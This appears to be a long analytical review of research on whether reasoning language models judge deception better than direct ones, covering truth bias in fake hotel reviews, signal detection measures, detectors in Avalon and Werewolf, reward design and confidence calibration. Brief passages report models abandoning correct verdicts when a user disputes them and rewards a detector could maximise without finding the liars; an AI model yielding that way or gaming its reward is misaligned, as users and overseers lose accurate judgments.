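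| o4-mini (reasoning, unpaired) | 94.0 | 95.0 | 76.5 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (direct, unpaired) | 53.0 | 51.5 | 21.5 | 55.0 | 51.5 | 50.5 |

Across the three pairs, the reasoning models judged an average of 59.33% of reviews honest, compared with 71.00% for the direct models. The reasoning models were more accurate in eight of the nine comparisons, averaging 63.4% against the direct models' 56.1%. Their 59.33% is at the bottom of the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people, although Barkett and colleagues describe the reasoning models as still more truth-biased than people.

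The average truth bias combines opposite results. o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged fewer reviews honest than their partners with every prompt, while R1 judged more. With the neutral prompt, R1 called 92.5% of reviews honest and V3 only 60.0%. Averaged over prompts, the differences within the pairs are −36, −22 and +23 percentage points. Their mean is −12 with a standard error of about 18, so three pairs can't show whether reasoning models in general are less truth-biased. Barkett and colleagues report highly significant differences between individual models, such as o3 and GPT-4.1, but those tests only show that the two models behave differently, not that reasoning is the cause.

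The result also depends on which models are averaged. With o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo included, the reasoning models judged 66.6% of reviews honest and the direct models 63.7%, which reverses the order. I don't prefer that average, since GPT-3.5 Turbo is much older than the other models.

### Better judgment or a lower threshold

Barkett and colleagues give separate accuracies for truths and lies, which agree with their overall figures to within half a point. These accuracies are enough to calculate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c). A higher c means the model needs more evidence before it answers "lie".

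| Model | d′, neutral | d′, deception mentioned | d′, base rate | c, neutral | c, deception mentioned | c, base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.16 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.56 | −0.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
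| DeepSeek V3 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

With the neutral prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly classified 99% of truthful reviews and 10% of deceptive ones, while o3 correctly classified 75% and 59%. o3's overall accuracy was 12.5 points higher, but its d′ was slightly lower. GPT-4.1 labeled only 11 reviews deceptive, and 10 of them were, while o3 labeled about 84 deceptive, and about 59 of them were.

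A judge with its threshold at the midpoint has an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For GPT-4.1 that would be about 70%, compared with the 67% o3 achieved. On these figures, GPT-4.1 distinguished real reviews from fake ones about as well as o3 did, but its threshold for answering "lie" was so high that it missed nine fakes in ten.

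This calculation is sensitive to small changes in the data, because z changes quickly near 0% and 100%. GPT-4.1's d′ would have been 0.77 if it had misjudged one more real review, and infinite if it had misjudged none (or 1.29 with the common adjustment that replaces 100% with 99.5%). The standard error of its d′ is about 0.4, roughly twice that of o3. The formula also assumes that suspicion varies equally for lies and truths, and if that assumption is wrong, it matters most for a judge with an extreme threshold. So the results from the neutral prompt are not good evidence that either model was the better judge.

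o3 did best with the prompt that mentions deception. Its d′ rose to 1.32, its threshold was almost exactly at the midpoint, and its accuracy of 74.5% matched the average that Loconte and colleagues found for automated classifiers. GPT-4.1's d′ with this prompt was 0.88. But the gap of 0.44 is only slightly larger than its standard error, and with the base-rate prompt GPT-4.1 was ahead by 0.37. Averaged over the three prompts, d′ was 1.04 for o3 and 1.06 for GPT-4.1. The difference in threshold can therefore account for the whole of o3's 12-point lead in average accuracy.

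In the other two pairs, the reasoning model had a higher d′ with every prompt, by an average of 0.23 for Anthropic and 0.35 for DeepSeek. With the neutral prompt, R1 had a slightly higher d′ than V3 but lower accuracy, because its threshold led it to miss 90% of the fakes.

Across all nine comparisons, the reasoning models' d′ was about 0.19 higher, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.40. This interval treats every verdict as independent, which overstates the evidence because the same reviews recur throughout. If each model's threshold had been at the midpoint, the gap in accuracy would have been about 3.6 points instead of 7.3.

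### A repeat with the same models

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested the same three pairs on 200 reviews from the same collection. The paper mainly studies what happens when a user disputes the verdict, but each model first judged every review once, using a prompt worded nearly the same as the one that mentions deception.

No model's accuracy differed by more than one point from the figure Barkett and colleagues reported. o3 got 73.5% right and GPT-4.1 got 56.0%. The reasoning model again had the higher d′ in each pair: 1.26 against 0.97 for OpenAI, 0.61 against 0.49 for Anthropic and 0.69 against 0.08 for DeepSeek. Drawing 200 new reviews would typically move each accuracy by about four points through chance alone, so the two studies probably used the same reviews, or mostly the same ones. If so, the repeat confirms that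 the models give stable answers but adds little evidence about how they would do on other reviews.

The Anthropic pair may compare two models of different sizes that both answered directly, in which case it contains no evidence about reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers directly unless the user switches on extended thinking, and Barkett and colleagues do not report which setting they used. Jittham mentions that reasoning was on for o3 and R1 but does not mention Sonnet. Jittham also limited every reply to 512 tokens, while Anthropic's extended thinking needs a budget of at least 1,024, so Sonnet almost certainly answered directly in that experiment. Its results there closely match the earlier ones, so it probably answered directly in both.

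No one seems to have repeated the comparison with models from late 2025 or 2026, so it is still based on models available in spring 2025. Far more capable models have since replaced them.

### Does reasoning interrupt the truth default?

Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning lowers truth bias because the intermediate steps make a model "slow down" before it settles on its default answer of "truthful". This would explain why o3 showed less truth bias than GPT-4.1. It does not explain why R1 and o4-mini, which reason at length, judged more than 90% of reviews honest with the neutral prompt. Nor does it explain why V3, which answers directly, judged only 60% honest. Barkett and colleagues cite o4-mini as a reason not to treat the correlation between reasoning and lower truth bias as causal.

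The prompts are also badly suited to testing a truth default, because all three raise the possibility of a lie from the start. A better test, following Markowitz and Hancock, would give the model a suspicious message without asking for a verdict, then check whether a reasoning model mentions deception more often than one that answers directly.

In the OpenAI and DeepSeek pairs, the reasoning models were on average more suspicious than the direct models mainly when the prompt mentioned deception. With that prompt, the reasoning models judged 59% of reviews honest and the direct models 73%. With the neutral prompt, the figures were 75% and 77%. If reasoning supplied suspicion that a model otherwise lacked, the gap should have been greatest with the neutral prompt. Reasoning may therefore have strengthened a suspicion that came from the prompt, but this is only a suggestion, because most of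 the reasoning models' extra drop comes from R1 alone. Something similar seems to have happened when Velutharambath's team told small models to analyse a text for deception cues before giving a verdict.

o3 may instead have guessed how the test worked. A model that reasons about a request to classify hotel reviews might infer that about half of them are fake, as they usually are in such experiments, and set its threshold to match. When the prompt stated that half were fake, the share that o3 judged honest moved by only one point from the neutral prompt, compared with about 10 points for GPT-4.1 and 18 for o4-mini. This is what one would expect if o3 had already assumed an even split, though it would also happen if o3 just had a threshold near the midpoint for other reasons. Reading the models' reasoning could help to distinguish these possibilities, but Barkett and colleagues analysed only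 the verdicts.

### Other differences within the pairs

Barkett and colleagues chose pairs from the same company so that the models would be similar in scale, design and training. This is better than comparing models from different companies, but the pairs still differ in much more than reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the small, cheap model of its generation, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was larger and several months newer. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4.1 and o3, or enough detail about their training to establish how else they differ.

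R1 and V3 are the most closely matched pair, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. They are also the only pair in which the reasoning model was more truth-biased. But the training that taught R1 to reason also changed its weights, so it could have changed R1's threshold whether or not R1 wrote out reasoning on a given review.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It also compared separate reasoning and direct models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The models answered 30 management questions rather than judging deception. Each question had a plain version and a version with an irrelevant change, such as a number that might pull an estimate towards it. The study measured bias as how far the answer moved between the two versions, as a fraction of the answer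 scale.

Reasoning did not reduce the bias in any of the four families. Pooled over the families, bias was 0.031 higher with reasoning (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). The biases tested did not include truth bias, so the result can't settle whether reasoning helps models judge lies, but it counts against the general idea that longer thinking overrides a model's default responses.

Kraishan also recorded how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens per answer whether the requested limit was 1,024 or 8,192, while R1 used more than 1,000 on average even when asked for none. Models labeled "reasoning models" can therefore reason for very different lengths, and Barkett and colleagues did not report how much theirs did. Only their base-rate prompt required a one-word answer, so with the other two prompts, a "direct" model could have written a few sentences of reasoning before its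 verdict.

### One collection of reviews

Loconte and colleagues found that 42% of the reports they surveyed used fake reviews. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that hotel reviews are a narrow test, but expect the ability to judge them to transfer to other kinds of statement. The evidence on truth bias gives some reason to doubt that it will. Velutharambath and colleagues found that Mistral's tendency to believe deceptive texts varied more between collections of texts than between English and German.

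The direction of the bias can reverse depending on the material. According to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged 71.7% of statements honest when people described their feelings about friends, but leaned towards "lie" when it judged interrogations about cheating. The material might therefore also change which of two models is more trusting. For example, o3 could be less trusting than GPT-4.1 about hotels but more trusting about alibis.

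The models may also have seen the reviews in training, since the collection has been public since 2011. Barkett and colleagues presume that they had, but believe the effect was too small to matter, which they did not test. The models had not memorised the labels, or they would have scored much higher than 75%. They could still have learned from published papers how the fake reviews tend to differ from the real ones, and a reasoning model might be better at recalling and applying such findings. That would improve its d′ on these reviews without making it better at detecting lies elsewhere. Testing the models on reviews written after their training, with unpublished labels, would rule this out.

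### Truth bias and sycophancy

Barkett and colleagues interpret some of their results as signs of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Their evidence is that GPT-4.1, o4-mini and R1 recognised most truths but few lies. On a balanced test, however, this pattern is the truth bias itself, so it is not evidence of what causes the bias.

Sycophancy also requires someone to please. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ELEPHANT* that earlier research measured it as agreement with the user's stated beliefs, and they extend the idea to cases in which a model protects the user's self-image. Neither definition fits the hotel task, because the user expresses no opinion and a stranger wrote the review. Answering "deceptive" would not contradict the user, who may well be hoping to catch fake reviews.

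The two tendencies could still both come from training models partly on human ratings, but results from two models fit this explanation poorly. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, so this training might make a model more likely to judge anyone honest, including hotel reviewers. Such a model should not lean towards "lie" in interrogations, as Gemini did. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged about half of the reviews honest with the neutral prompt, but only 21.5% with the base-rate prompt, which stated that half were fake.

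A direct test for sycophancy would keep the reviews the same, vary what the user appears to believe or who appears to have written the reviews, and check whether the verdicts follow the user's apparent wishes. Jittham came close to this by having the user dispute each verdict. Across the six models, the correlation between initial truth bias and the rate of abandoning correct verdicts was −0.16, with an interval from about −0.85 to 0.70, which is too imprecise to show whether the two are related. GPT-4.1, the most truth-biased of the six, changed its verdict least often.

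## Games with known liars and detectors trained to reason

A judge of hotel reviews has little to check the text against, so its reasoning tends to rely on general ideas about how liars write. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon, a judge can compare each player's statements with the rules, the votes and what other players say. People judged headlines better when they stopped to compare them with what they knew, and reasoning should give a model a similar chance to improve its judgments in these games.

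So far, asking untrained models to reason more about these games has helped little. Training models on labelled examples has helped much more, but no experiment has shown how much of that gain comes from the reasoning.

### What a judge can check

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of Avalon with three good players and two evil ones. Each round, a small team goes on a quest and its members secretly play "pass" or "fail". Good players must play "pass", and a single "fail" makes the quest fail. If a good player goes on a two-person quest with player 4 and it fails, that player knows that player 4 is evil and that the other evil player is one of the remaining three. Votes and statements may narrow it down further.

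Software can do this kind of elimination exactly. In *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a language model translated game logs into constraints. A solver then discarded every assignment of roles that the events ruled out and weighted the rest by what players had said. The solver identified exact roles with 34% accuracy from the public record of Avalon games between people, compared with 27% for random guessing, so the record contained usable evidence. A language model that read the same games did worse than chance, at 14%, and reached only 19% even with the solver's results in its prompt.

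Most of these studies score a judge on identifying hidden roles, which is not the same as detecting lies. Mafia members say many true things, and in the full version of Avalon, Merlin, who is on the good side, has to mislead others to stay hidden. *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark, instead has both the speaker and the other players label individual statements.

### Single statements in Werewolf

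*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also labels individual statements, using recordings of One Night Ultimate Werewolf. In this game, some players secretly look at or swap role cards during a "night" phase before the discussion. The researchers noted these actions by hand. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled 2,360 statements as true, false or neutral according to what the speaker knew at the time. A player who claims their old role, unaware that someone has swapped their card, therefore still counts as honest. The neutral label covers questions, guesses and opinions.

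People checked a fifth of the labels in one of the two collections and agreed with 96.6% of them. Most statements are neutral, so agreement on the true and false ones could be lower.

Kang and colleagues then tested 12 models that saw the conversation but not the roles or night actions. The best model scored 76.4% on the 819 statements in the same collection, below the 84.5% it would have scored by answering "neutral" every time. Only 127 of the statements were labelled true or false, and Llama 3 8B got 87 of these right without recognising any lies. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched only 68.6% of the labels it had produced when it could see the night actions. The two tasks used different prompts, but the missing evidence probably explains much of the disagreement.

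The study also compared several ways of prompting GPT-4o mini. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompt | Neutral statements right (of 692) | True or false statements right (of 127) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 493 | 50 |
| Chain of thought | 488 | 52 |
| Reason about what each player believes and wants | 346 | 16 |
| Describe face, body and voice, then reason | 546 | 45 |
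| Keep updated notes on what each player knows | 526 | 53 |
| Ordinary prompt, earlier dialogue removed | 574 | 17 |

With chain of thought, the model got two more of the 127 statements that matter right, which is no evidence of an effect. Kang and colleagues attribute the models' failures partly to weak theory of mind, yet the model did worst, both on neutral statements and overall, when prompted to reason about beliefs. It did better when it kept notes, but nearly all of that advantage came from recognising neutral statements.

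Removing the earlier dialogue made a much larger difference. With the dialogue, the model got 33 more true or false statements right, but it also misjudged 81 more neutral ones. The dialogue seems to have made the model more likely to call statements true or false, but it's less clear that it made the model better at telling true, false and neutral statements apart.

Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026), in *Looking Into The Past*, found a similar shift in the opposite direction. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,384 messages from Avalon games, 82% of them honest. Adding the earlier dialogue raised accuracy from 37.8% to 69.5%, but the average of its accuracy on honest messages and its accuracy on lies rose only from 52.0% to 52.5%. If nearly every reply contained a verdict, the share of messages the model called deceptive fell from about 71% to about 22%, while its d′ rose only from roughly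 0.12 to 0.16. Because most of the messages were honest, becoming more trusting was enough to produce the higher accuracy.

### A detector that suspects ordinary play

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo transcripts of Mafia games and asked it to name the two mafia members. The transcripts came from 35 games between GPT-4o agents and 28 between people, cut off after each day of play. It named at least one mafia member in 52.3% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones, compared with about 38% and 40% for random guesses. It named both in 8.1% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones, compared with about 2% and 3% for random guesses.

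Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do. The six-point gap is too small to support that conclusion, since its standard error is about seven points even if every transcript is treated as independent.

Accuracy on the model games rose from 31% after one day to 69% after three. Part of this rise comes from having fewer suspects, because the mafia kill a bystander each night. After two nights, a ten-player game has only eight possible suspects, and picking two of them at random would name at least one mafia member 46% of the time. The detector's 69% is higher than that, so it was also using information from the votes or the talk.

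Its written reasoning was often poor. In two transcripts where the mafia were Stevie and River, it correctly suspected River but also accused bystanders:

- It suspected Ronny because many players had voted against him, he defended himself, and he suggested that others were steering the conversation.
- It suspected Elliot partly because he had accused River and voted against him, although mafia members rarely vote against each other.
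- It also held it against Elliot and River that they took part steadily "without drawing direct suspicion".

The detector treated attracting suspicion as evidence against Ronny and avoiding it as evidence against Elliot. A cue carries no information if its presence and absence both point to guilt, even if each sentence of the reasoning sounds reasonable. Kao and colleagues did not compare these verdicts with direct ones, so the examples show how the reasoning can go wrong but not whether the detector would have done better without it.

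### Training a model to track beliefs

Saad and colleagues trained a model to reason about Avalon in a fixed order. After each round, a good player called the Investigator writes a trace about the other four players:

1. For each player, it gives the best explanation of their behaviour if they are good and the best if they are evil, and chooses one.
2. It rates its suspicion of each player on a five-step scale.
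3. It states what each player believes.
4. For strongly suspected players only, it states what they want the Investigator to believe, and why.
5. It writes a statement to the group and names the suspected evil players.

Saad and colleagues trained the detector, Qwen3-8B, on 225 simulated games with dialogue and traces written by language models, and kept another 25 games for testing. The detector first learned to imitate the training traces. It then wrote 16 traces for each game position during reinforcement learning, which made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

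Some versions of the detector also named the tactic behind each statement, such as deflection or cherry-picking. Some versions were trained with the five original rewards, two of which the detector could maximize without identifying the evil players. Others used a revised set that replaced those two with rewards for correctly judging players good or evil and for suspecting evil players more than good ones. The table shows the percentage of games in which the detector ended by naming both evil players and nobody else.

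| Version | Simulated games, imitation only | Simulated games, with reinforcement | Human games, imitation only | Human games, with reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, original rewards | 36.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 30.0 |
| Beliefs, revised rewards | 38.7 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Beliefs and tactics, original rewards | 52.0 | 48.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| Beliefs and tactics, revised rewards | 48.0 | 72.0 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

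Without training, the model solved 24% of the simulated games with the beliefs prompt and 48% with the tactics prompt. The best detector solved 18 of 25 (72%). Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 18 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16, both without training on these games.

Every version tracks beliefs, including the untrained ones, so the experiment can't show what belief tracking contributes. It does show that belief tracking is not enough for reinforcement learning to help, because with the same kind of trace, training added about 25 points under the revised rewards and nothing under the original ones. The difference came from what the rewards scored, and the revised rewards depended more heavily on the true roles.

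In 20 games between people, the gains did not carry over to the final verdict. The untrained model solved 40% of the games with one prompt and 20% with the other, and reinforcement learning never improved on imitation. Trained detectors were better at identifying evil players over the course of a game, mainly because they named more of them correctly. One likely reason for the weak transfer is that the simulated players spoke according to assigned tactics, many of which only evil players could use. A detector could therefore learn to recognize how a language model writes those tactics without learning how people lie.

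Saad and colleagues argue that the dialogue supplies most of the evidence, because quest results alone identify the evil pair in only 12 of the 250 games, while the example traces identify it in 233. That comparison probably overstates the dialogue's contribution. The software that generated votes and teams took players' roles into account, so the votes and teams are also evidence. The model that selected the example traces could also see the true roles and used them to break ties.

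### Rewarding reasoning about video and sound

Song, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkDeception*, applied similar training to recordings of people. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, works through the words, then the face, then the voice, and then looks for conflicts between them before it gives a verdict. It first imitated reasoning written by a larger model. During reinforcement learning, it moved from easier cases to lies with fewer visible or audible signs. The total reward is a weighted sum:

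R = α_f R_format + α_a R_accuracy + α_r (R_visual + R_audio + R_logic) / 3

R_format is 1 if the response has the required structure, and R_accuracy is 1 if the verdict is right. For R_visual and R_audio, a small judge model checks the description of the face and voice against measurements such as muscle movements and pitch.

R_logic depends on the true label, so it tests reasoning less than its name suggests. The model gains 1 for describing a conflict if the statement is a lie and loses 1 for doing so if the statement is honest, which makes describing a conflict close to giving a second verdict. The model also loses 1 if it misses a lie, lists no suspicious features and describes no conflict.

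This last rule favours suspicion. Let p be the probability that the statement is a lie. When the model has listed no suspicious features, describing a conflict earns 2p − 1 on average and describing none earns −p, so describing a conflict is better whenever p exceeds one third. When the model has listed suspicious features, describing none earns zero, so p must exceed one half. The model thus needs less evidence to allege a conflict when it has listed nothing suspicious. Song and colleagues do not report accuracy on truths and lies separately, so it's unclear whether the trained model leans towards "lie".

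The table gives average accuracy over four collections, two of which were used to train the model. The other two, courtroom clips and a television guessing game, were used only for testing.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.2 |
| Imitation only | 58.0 |
| Imitation, then rewards for format and accuracy | 67.4 |
| Full version | 73.8 |
| Full version without visual and audio rewards | 69.3 |
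| Full version without logic reward | 70.9 |

The full version scored 24.6 points higher than the untrained model. Imitation contributed 8.8 of those points, the simple rewards added 9.4, and the reasoning rewards and easy-to-hard schedule together added the remaining 6.4. Removing the visual and audio rewards lowered the score by 4.5 points, while removing the logic reward lowered it by 2.9, so checking descriptions against the recording seems to have helped more than the logic reward did.

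These ablations compare ways of training a model that always reasons. Song and colleagues also trained three conventional classifiers on only the recordings and their labels, which gives a rough idea of how well a model can learn from labels without reasoning. The best classifier averaged 63.6% across its four published scores, above the model trained only to imitate reasoning and about four points below the one trained with simple rewards. But the classifiers differ from Qwen in size and design, so the four-point gap can't be attributed to reasoning either.

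### Reasoning, training or a richer record

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the possible sources of these gains. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for correctly inferring which team each Avalon player was on. The table shows the model's approximate accuracy after seeing different amounts of the game.

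| Record available | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission 1 | 58 | 71 |
| Mission 2 | 48 | 85 |
| Mission 3 | 41 | 80 |

Before training, the model did worse as evidence accumulated, but after training it did better with the longer records than with the first mission alone. The same was true in Werewolf. These results come from a single training run per game, but they would explain why more dialogue did little to help Gemini tell honest Avalon messages from deceptive ones, since a richer record may help only a judge that has learned what to look for.

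Longer reasoning does not explain the improvement. In four repeated runs on Werewolf, performance rose by 15 to 36 points, but responses did not consistently get longer. In another Avalon experiment, the model played the Assassin, who can win at the end by identifying Merlin. It won more often as its responses became shorter, because it learned to agree briefly during the missions and save its effort for the final guess.

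Zhang and colleagues also tested belief tracking without training. In Werewolf, prompting players on the good side to keep explicit beliefs about hidden roles raised the win rates of all five models by 1 to 9 percentage points, with an average of 4.8. This is some evidence that structured reasoning helps by itself. But winning also depends on persuading others, so better detection may not fully explain the gains.

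To isolate the effect of reasoning, a study would need to train two copies of the same model on the same labelled lies, one to answer directly and one to reason first. Testing both on short and full records would then show whether reasoning helps more when there is more to check. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Lies outside the game

Players in a hidden-role game know that someone is lying, and usually how many people are, whereas someone listening to a friend or a customer doesn't know whether there is a lie to find. A detector that must name two of four players only has to rank them by suspicion. It doesn't need a threshold for how much evidence justifies an accusation, so this kind of test can't measure truth bias or whether reasoning reduces it.

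Lies in a game also differ from everyday lies in that the rules permit them and a player who is caught loses only the game. Even within Werewolf, behaviour varies with experience. In Kang and colleagues' recordings, 52% of experienced players' statements about their own identity were false, compared with 19% for novices. Outside games, there is rarely a complete record of who did what. A court may be able to compare testimony with documents and other witnesses, but much of what a witness describes has left no record. Kang and colleagues warn against using models trained on their data for interrogation or hiring.

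The courtroom clips in *ThinkDeception* offer a limited test of transfer, since Song and colleagues kept them out of training. The full version got 71.2% of them right, compared with 40.2% for the untrained model. But Gemma 2 9B scored 69.6% when Miah and colleagues had it give direct verdicts on the transcripts from the same collection. Any mistakes the juries made also affect both models' scores.

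## What longer reasoning does to a judge's confidence

Longer reasoning can change how confident a judge is even when its verdicts stay about as accurate as before. This matters because someone who might ask another question at 55% confidence that a speaker is lying might feel justified in making an accusation at 95%. People tend to become more confident after thinking or talking a case over, whether or not they become more accurate. In some 2025 experiments on language models, longer reasoning brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, but in others it made the models more overconfident.

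### Confidence and accuracy in people

People who are confident in their judgments about whether someone is lying are hardly more accurate than people who are hesitant. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, pooled 18 samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy, not significantly different from zero. Judges were more confident when they were more trusting, whether or not the messages were true, and when they were close to the person they were judging. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022), in *The confidence‐accuracy relation*, reanalysed 12 studies with 2,817 participants and found no relationship on any of several measures.

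The paper *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* criticizes earlier research for mostly correlating each judge's average confidence with that judge's accuracy. This correlation shows whether confident people are better judges, but not whether a person's confident verdicts are right more often than their hesitant ones, which signal detection theory predicts for any judge with some ability to tell lies from truths. The paper reports that high-confidence verdicts were more accurate than low-confidence ones.

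The theory also predicts how large the difference should be. If the judge's threshold is at the midpoint, a verdict based on suspicion x standard deviations from the threshold is right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d′x)). For the human baseline, with a d′ of 0.20, that is 55% at one standard deviation and 60% at two. With a d′ of 1, it would be 73% and 88%. Even if people's confidence tracked the strength of their suspicion perfectly, at the human baseline it would correlate only about 0.06 with being right, so it would be nearly useless in a typical experiment despite carrying some information. *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, a meta-analysis of 45 experiments, found a small positive correlation.

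Experience does not seem to make people better judges of deception. According to Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), police and other professionals typically do no better than laypeople, although the law enforcement community assumes that investigators can become highly accurate.

Deliberating in a group raises confidence more consistently than accuracy. *Group and individual accuracy in deception detection* (Park, Levine and colleagues, 2002) compared 129 people who judged either alone or in groups. The groups were no more accurate and no less truth-biased, but their members were significantly more confident. In *Individual and small group accuracy in judging truthful and deceptive communication* (Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues, 2004), students discussed ten filmed speakers in groups of six. Discussion made them better at judging lies but not truths, and again made them more confident.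 Groups could also declare themselves "hung", and those that did so more often were more accurate, probably because they gave no verdict on the hardest speakers.

Extra time can have a similar effect on a person thinking alone. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on deductive reasoning in which people with more time to think reported more confidence in their answers, even when the answers did not change.

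### One line of reasoning or many

The sharpening described earlier is another reason language models can become overconfident. When a model gives a verdict directly, it roughly averages over many possible lines of reasoning, whereas writing out a chain of reasoning commits it to one.

Suppose the evidence in a statement supports "lie" with probability 0.6, and reasoning can add nothing to it. A judge that says "lie" with 60% confidence is right 60% of the time, and its Brier score is:

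0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Now suppose the judge writes a chain of thought that ends in certainty, concluding "lie" in 60% of runs and "truth" in the other 40%. It is right when the chain and the facts happen to agree:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Because the judge always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals the share of verdicts it gets wrong, 0.48. This is twice as bad as before, and nearly twice the 0.25 it would score by always reporting 50%.

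Running the model many times recovers the lost information. If the judge's confidence is the share of "lie" verdicts among n independent chains, the expected Brier score is 0.24 + 0.24/n. The table also shows how often the majority verdict is right.

| Chains | Brier score | Majority verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 54% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 57% |
| No limit | 0.24 | 60% |

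The direct verdict has this advantage only if someone reads its probability or always takes the likelier answer. A model that picks "lie" or "truth" with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and prints only the word, is also right 52% of the time.

Moving toward certainty does no harm if the judge finds evidence through longer reasoning that its direct verdict missed. A judge that is always certain by the end matches the Brier score of 0.24 if it is right 76% of the time. That accuracy is hard to reach when detecting lies, since automated text classifiers average about 74%.

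Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the chains share. If the model treats vagueness as a sign of lying in nearly every chain, 90% of chains might say "lie" when the evidence supports only a 60% probability of lying. The Brier score then stays at 0.33 however many chains the experimenter runs. Agreement between chains is a weaker reason for confidence than it looks, because it shows only that the model is consistent.

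### Sharpening in models that judge text

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured sharpening in models that judge the quality of other models' answers. In one setup, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a brief explanation. The researchers could use either the most likely score or the mean of all nine scores, weighted by probability. They then checked whether the judge preferred the same answer as people did.

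On RewardBench, a benchmark of such preferences, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores (rescaled to 0–1) fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it. The spread also narrowed in every other comparison that Wang and colleagues report for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

How much reasoning reduced accuracy depended on whether the researchers used the judge's most likely score or the mean of its score distribution. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely score, and from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean. The larger gain with the mean is expected if reasoning sharpens the distribution, because the mean uses the spread that sharpening removes. Across four models, with answers scored separately or in pairs, scoring with the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

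GPT-4o, however, lost very little accuracy. When it scored RewardBench answers separately, it was 87.4% accurate with reasoning and 88.0% without, although reasoning shrank the spread by more than half. Accuracy fell mostly in the smaller models.

Reasoning usually helped when the judge picked the better of two answers instead of scoring them. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, the small model Prometheus-2-7B was right 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models find it hard to compare two texts at once, so they gain more from reasoning than they lose from sharpening. Judging whether one statement is a lie looks more like scoring a single answer, where reasoning tended to hurt. But predicting which answer people prefer is a different task from judging whether a speaker is honest, so the comparison is only suggestive.

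### Reasoning that considers alternatives

Reasoning models often reconsider their first idea in their chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families. Both kinds reasoned step by step about trivia or exam questions, answered, and chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

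On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the two highest confidence bands more than 80% of the time. Its expected calibration error was 0.129, compared with 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from the same family. The two were almost equally accurate, at 71.8% and 72.7%, so the better calibration did not come from knowing more answers.

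The published results for Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on are identical to those of a separate model, QwQ, on every measure in the two main tables. One set is probably a copying error, so I'd put little trust in the comparison between Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. It would otherwise have been the cleanest comparison, because both modes use the same weights.

Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning and asked the model again for an answer and a confidence level. NonambigQA is another set of factual questions.

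| Reasoning the model could see | TriviaQA accuracy (%) | TriviaQA calibration error | NonambigQA accuracy (%) | NonambigQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 72.7 | 0.042 | 49.1 | 0.195 |
| Without its final assessment of its own confidence | 72.2 | 0.063 | 49.4 | 0.187 |
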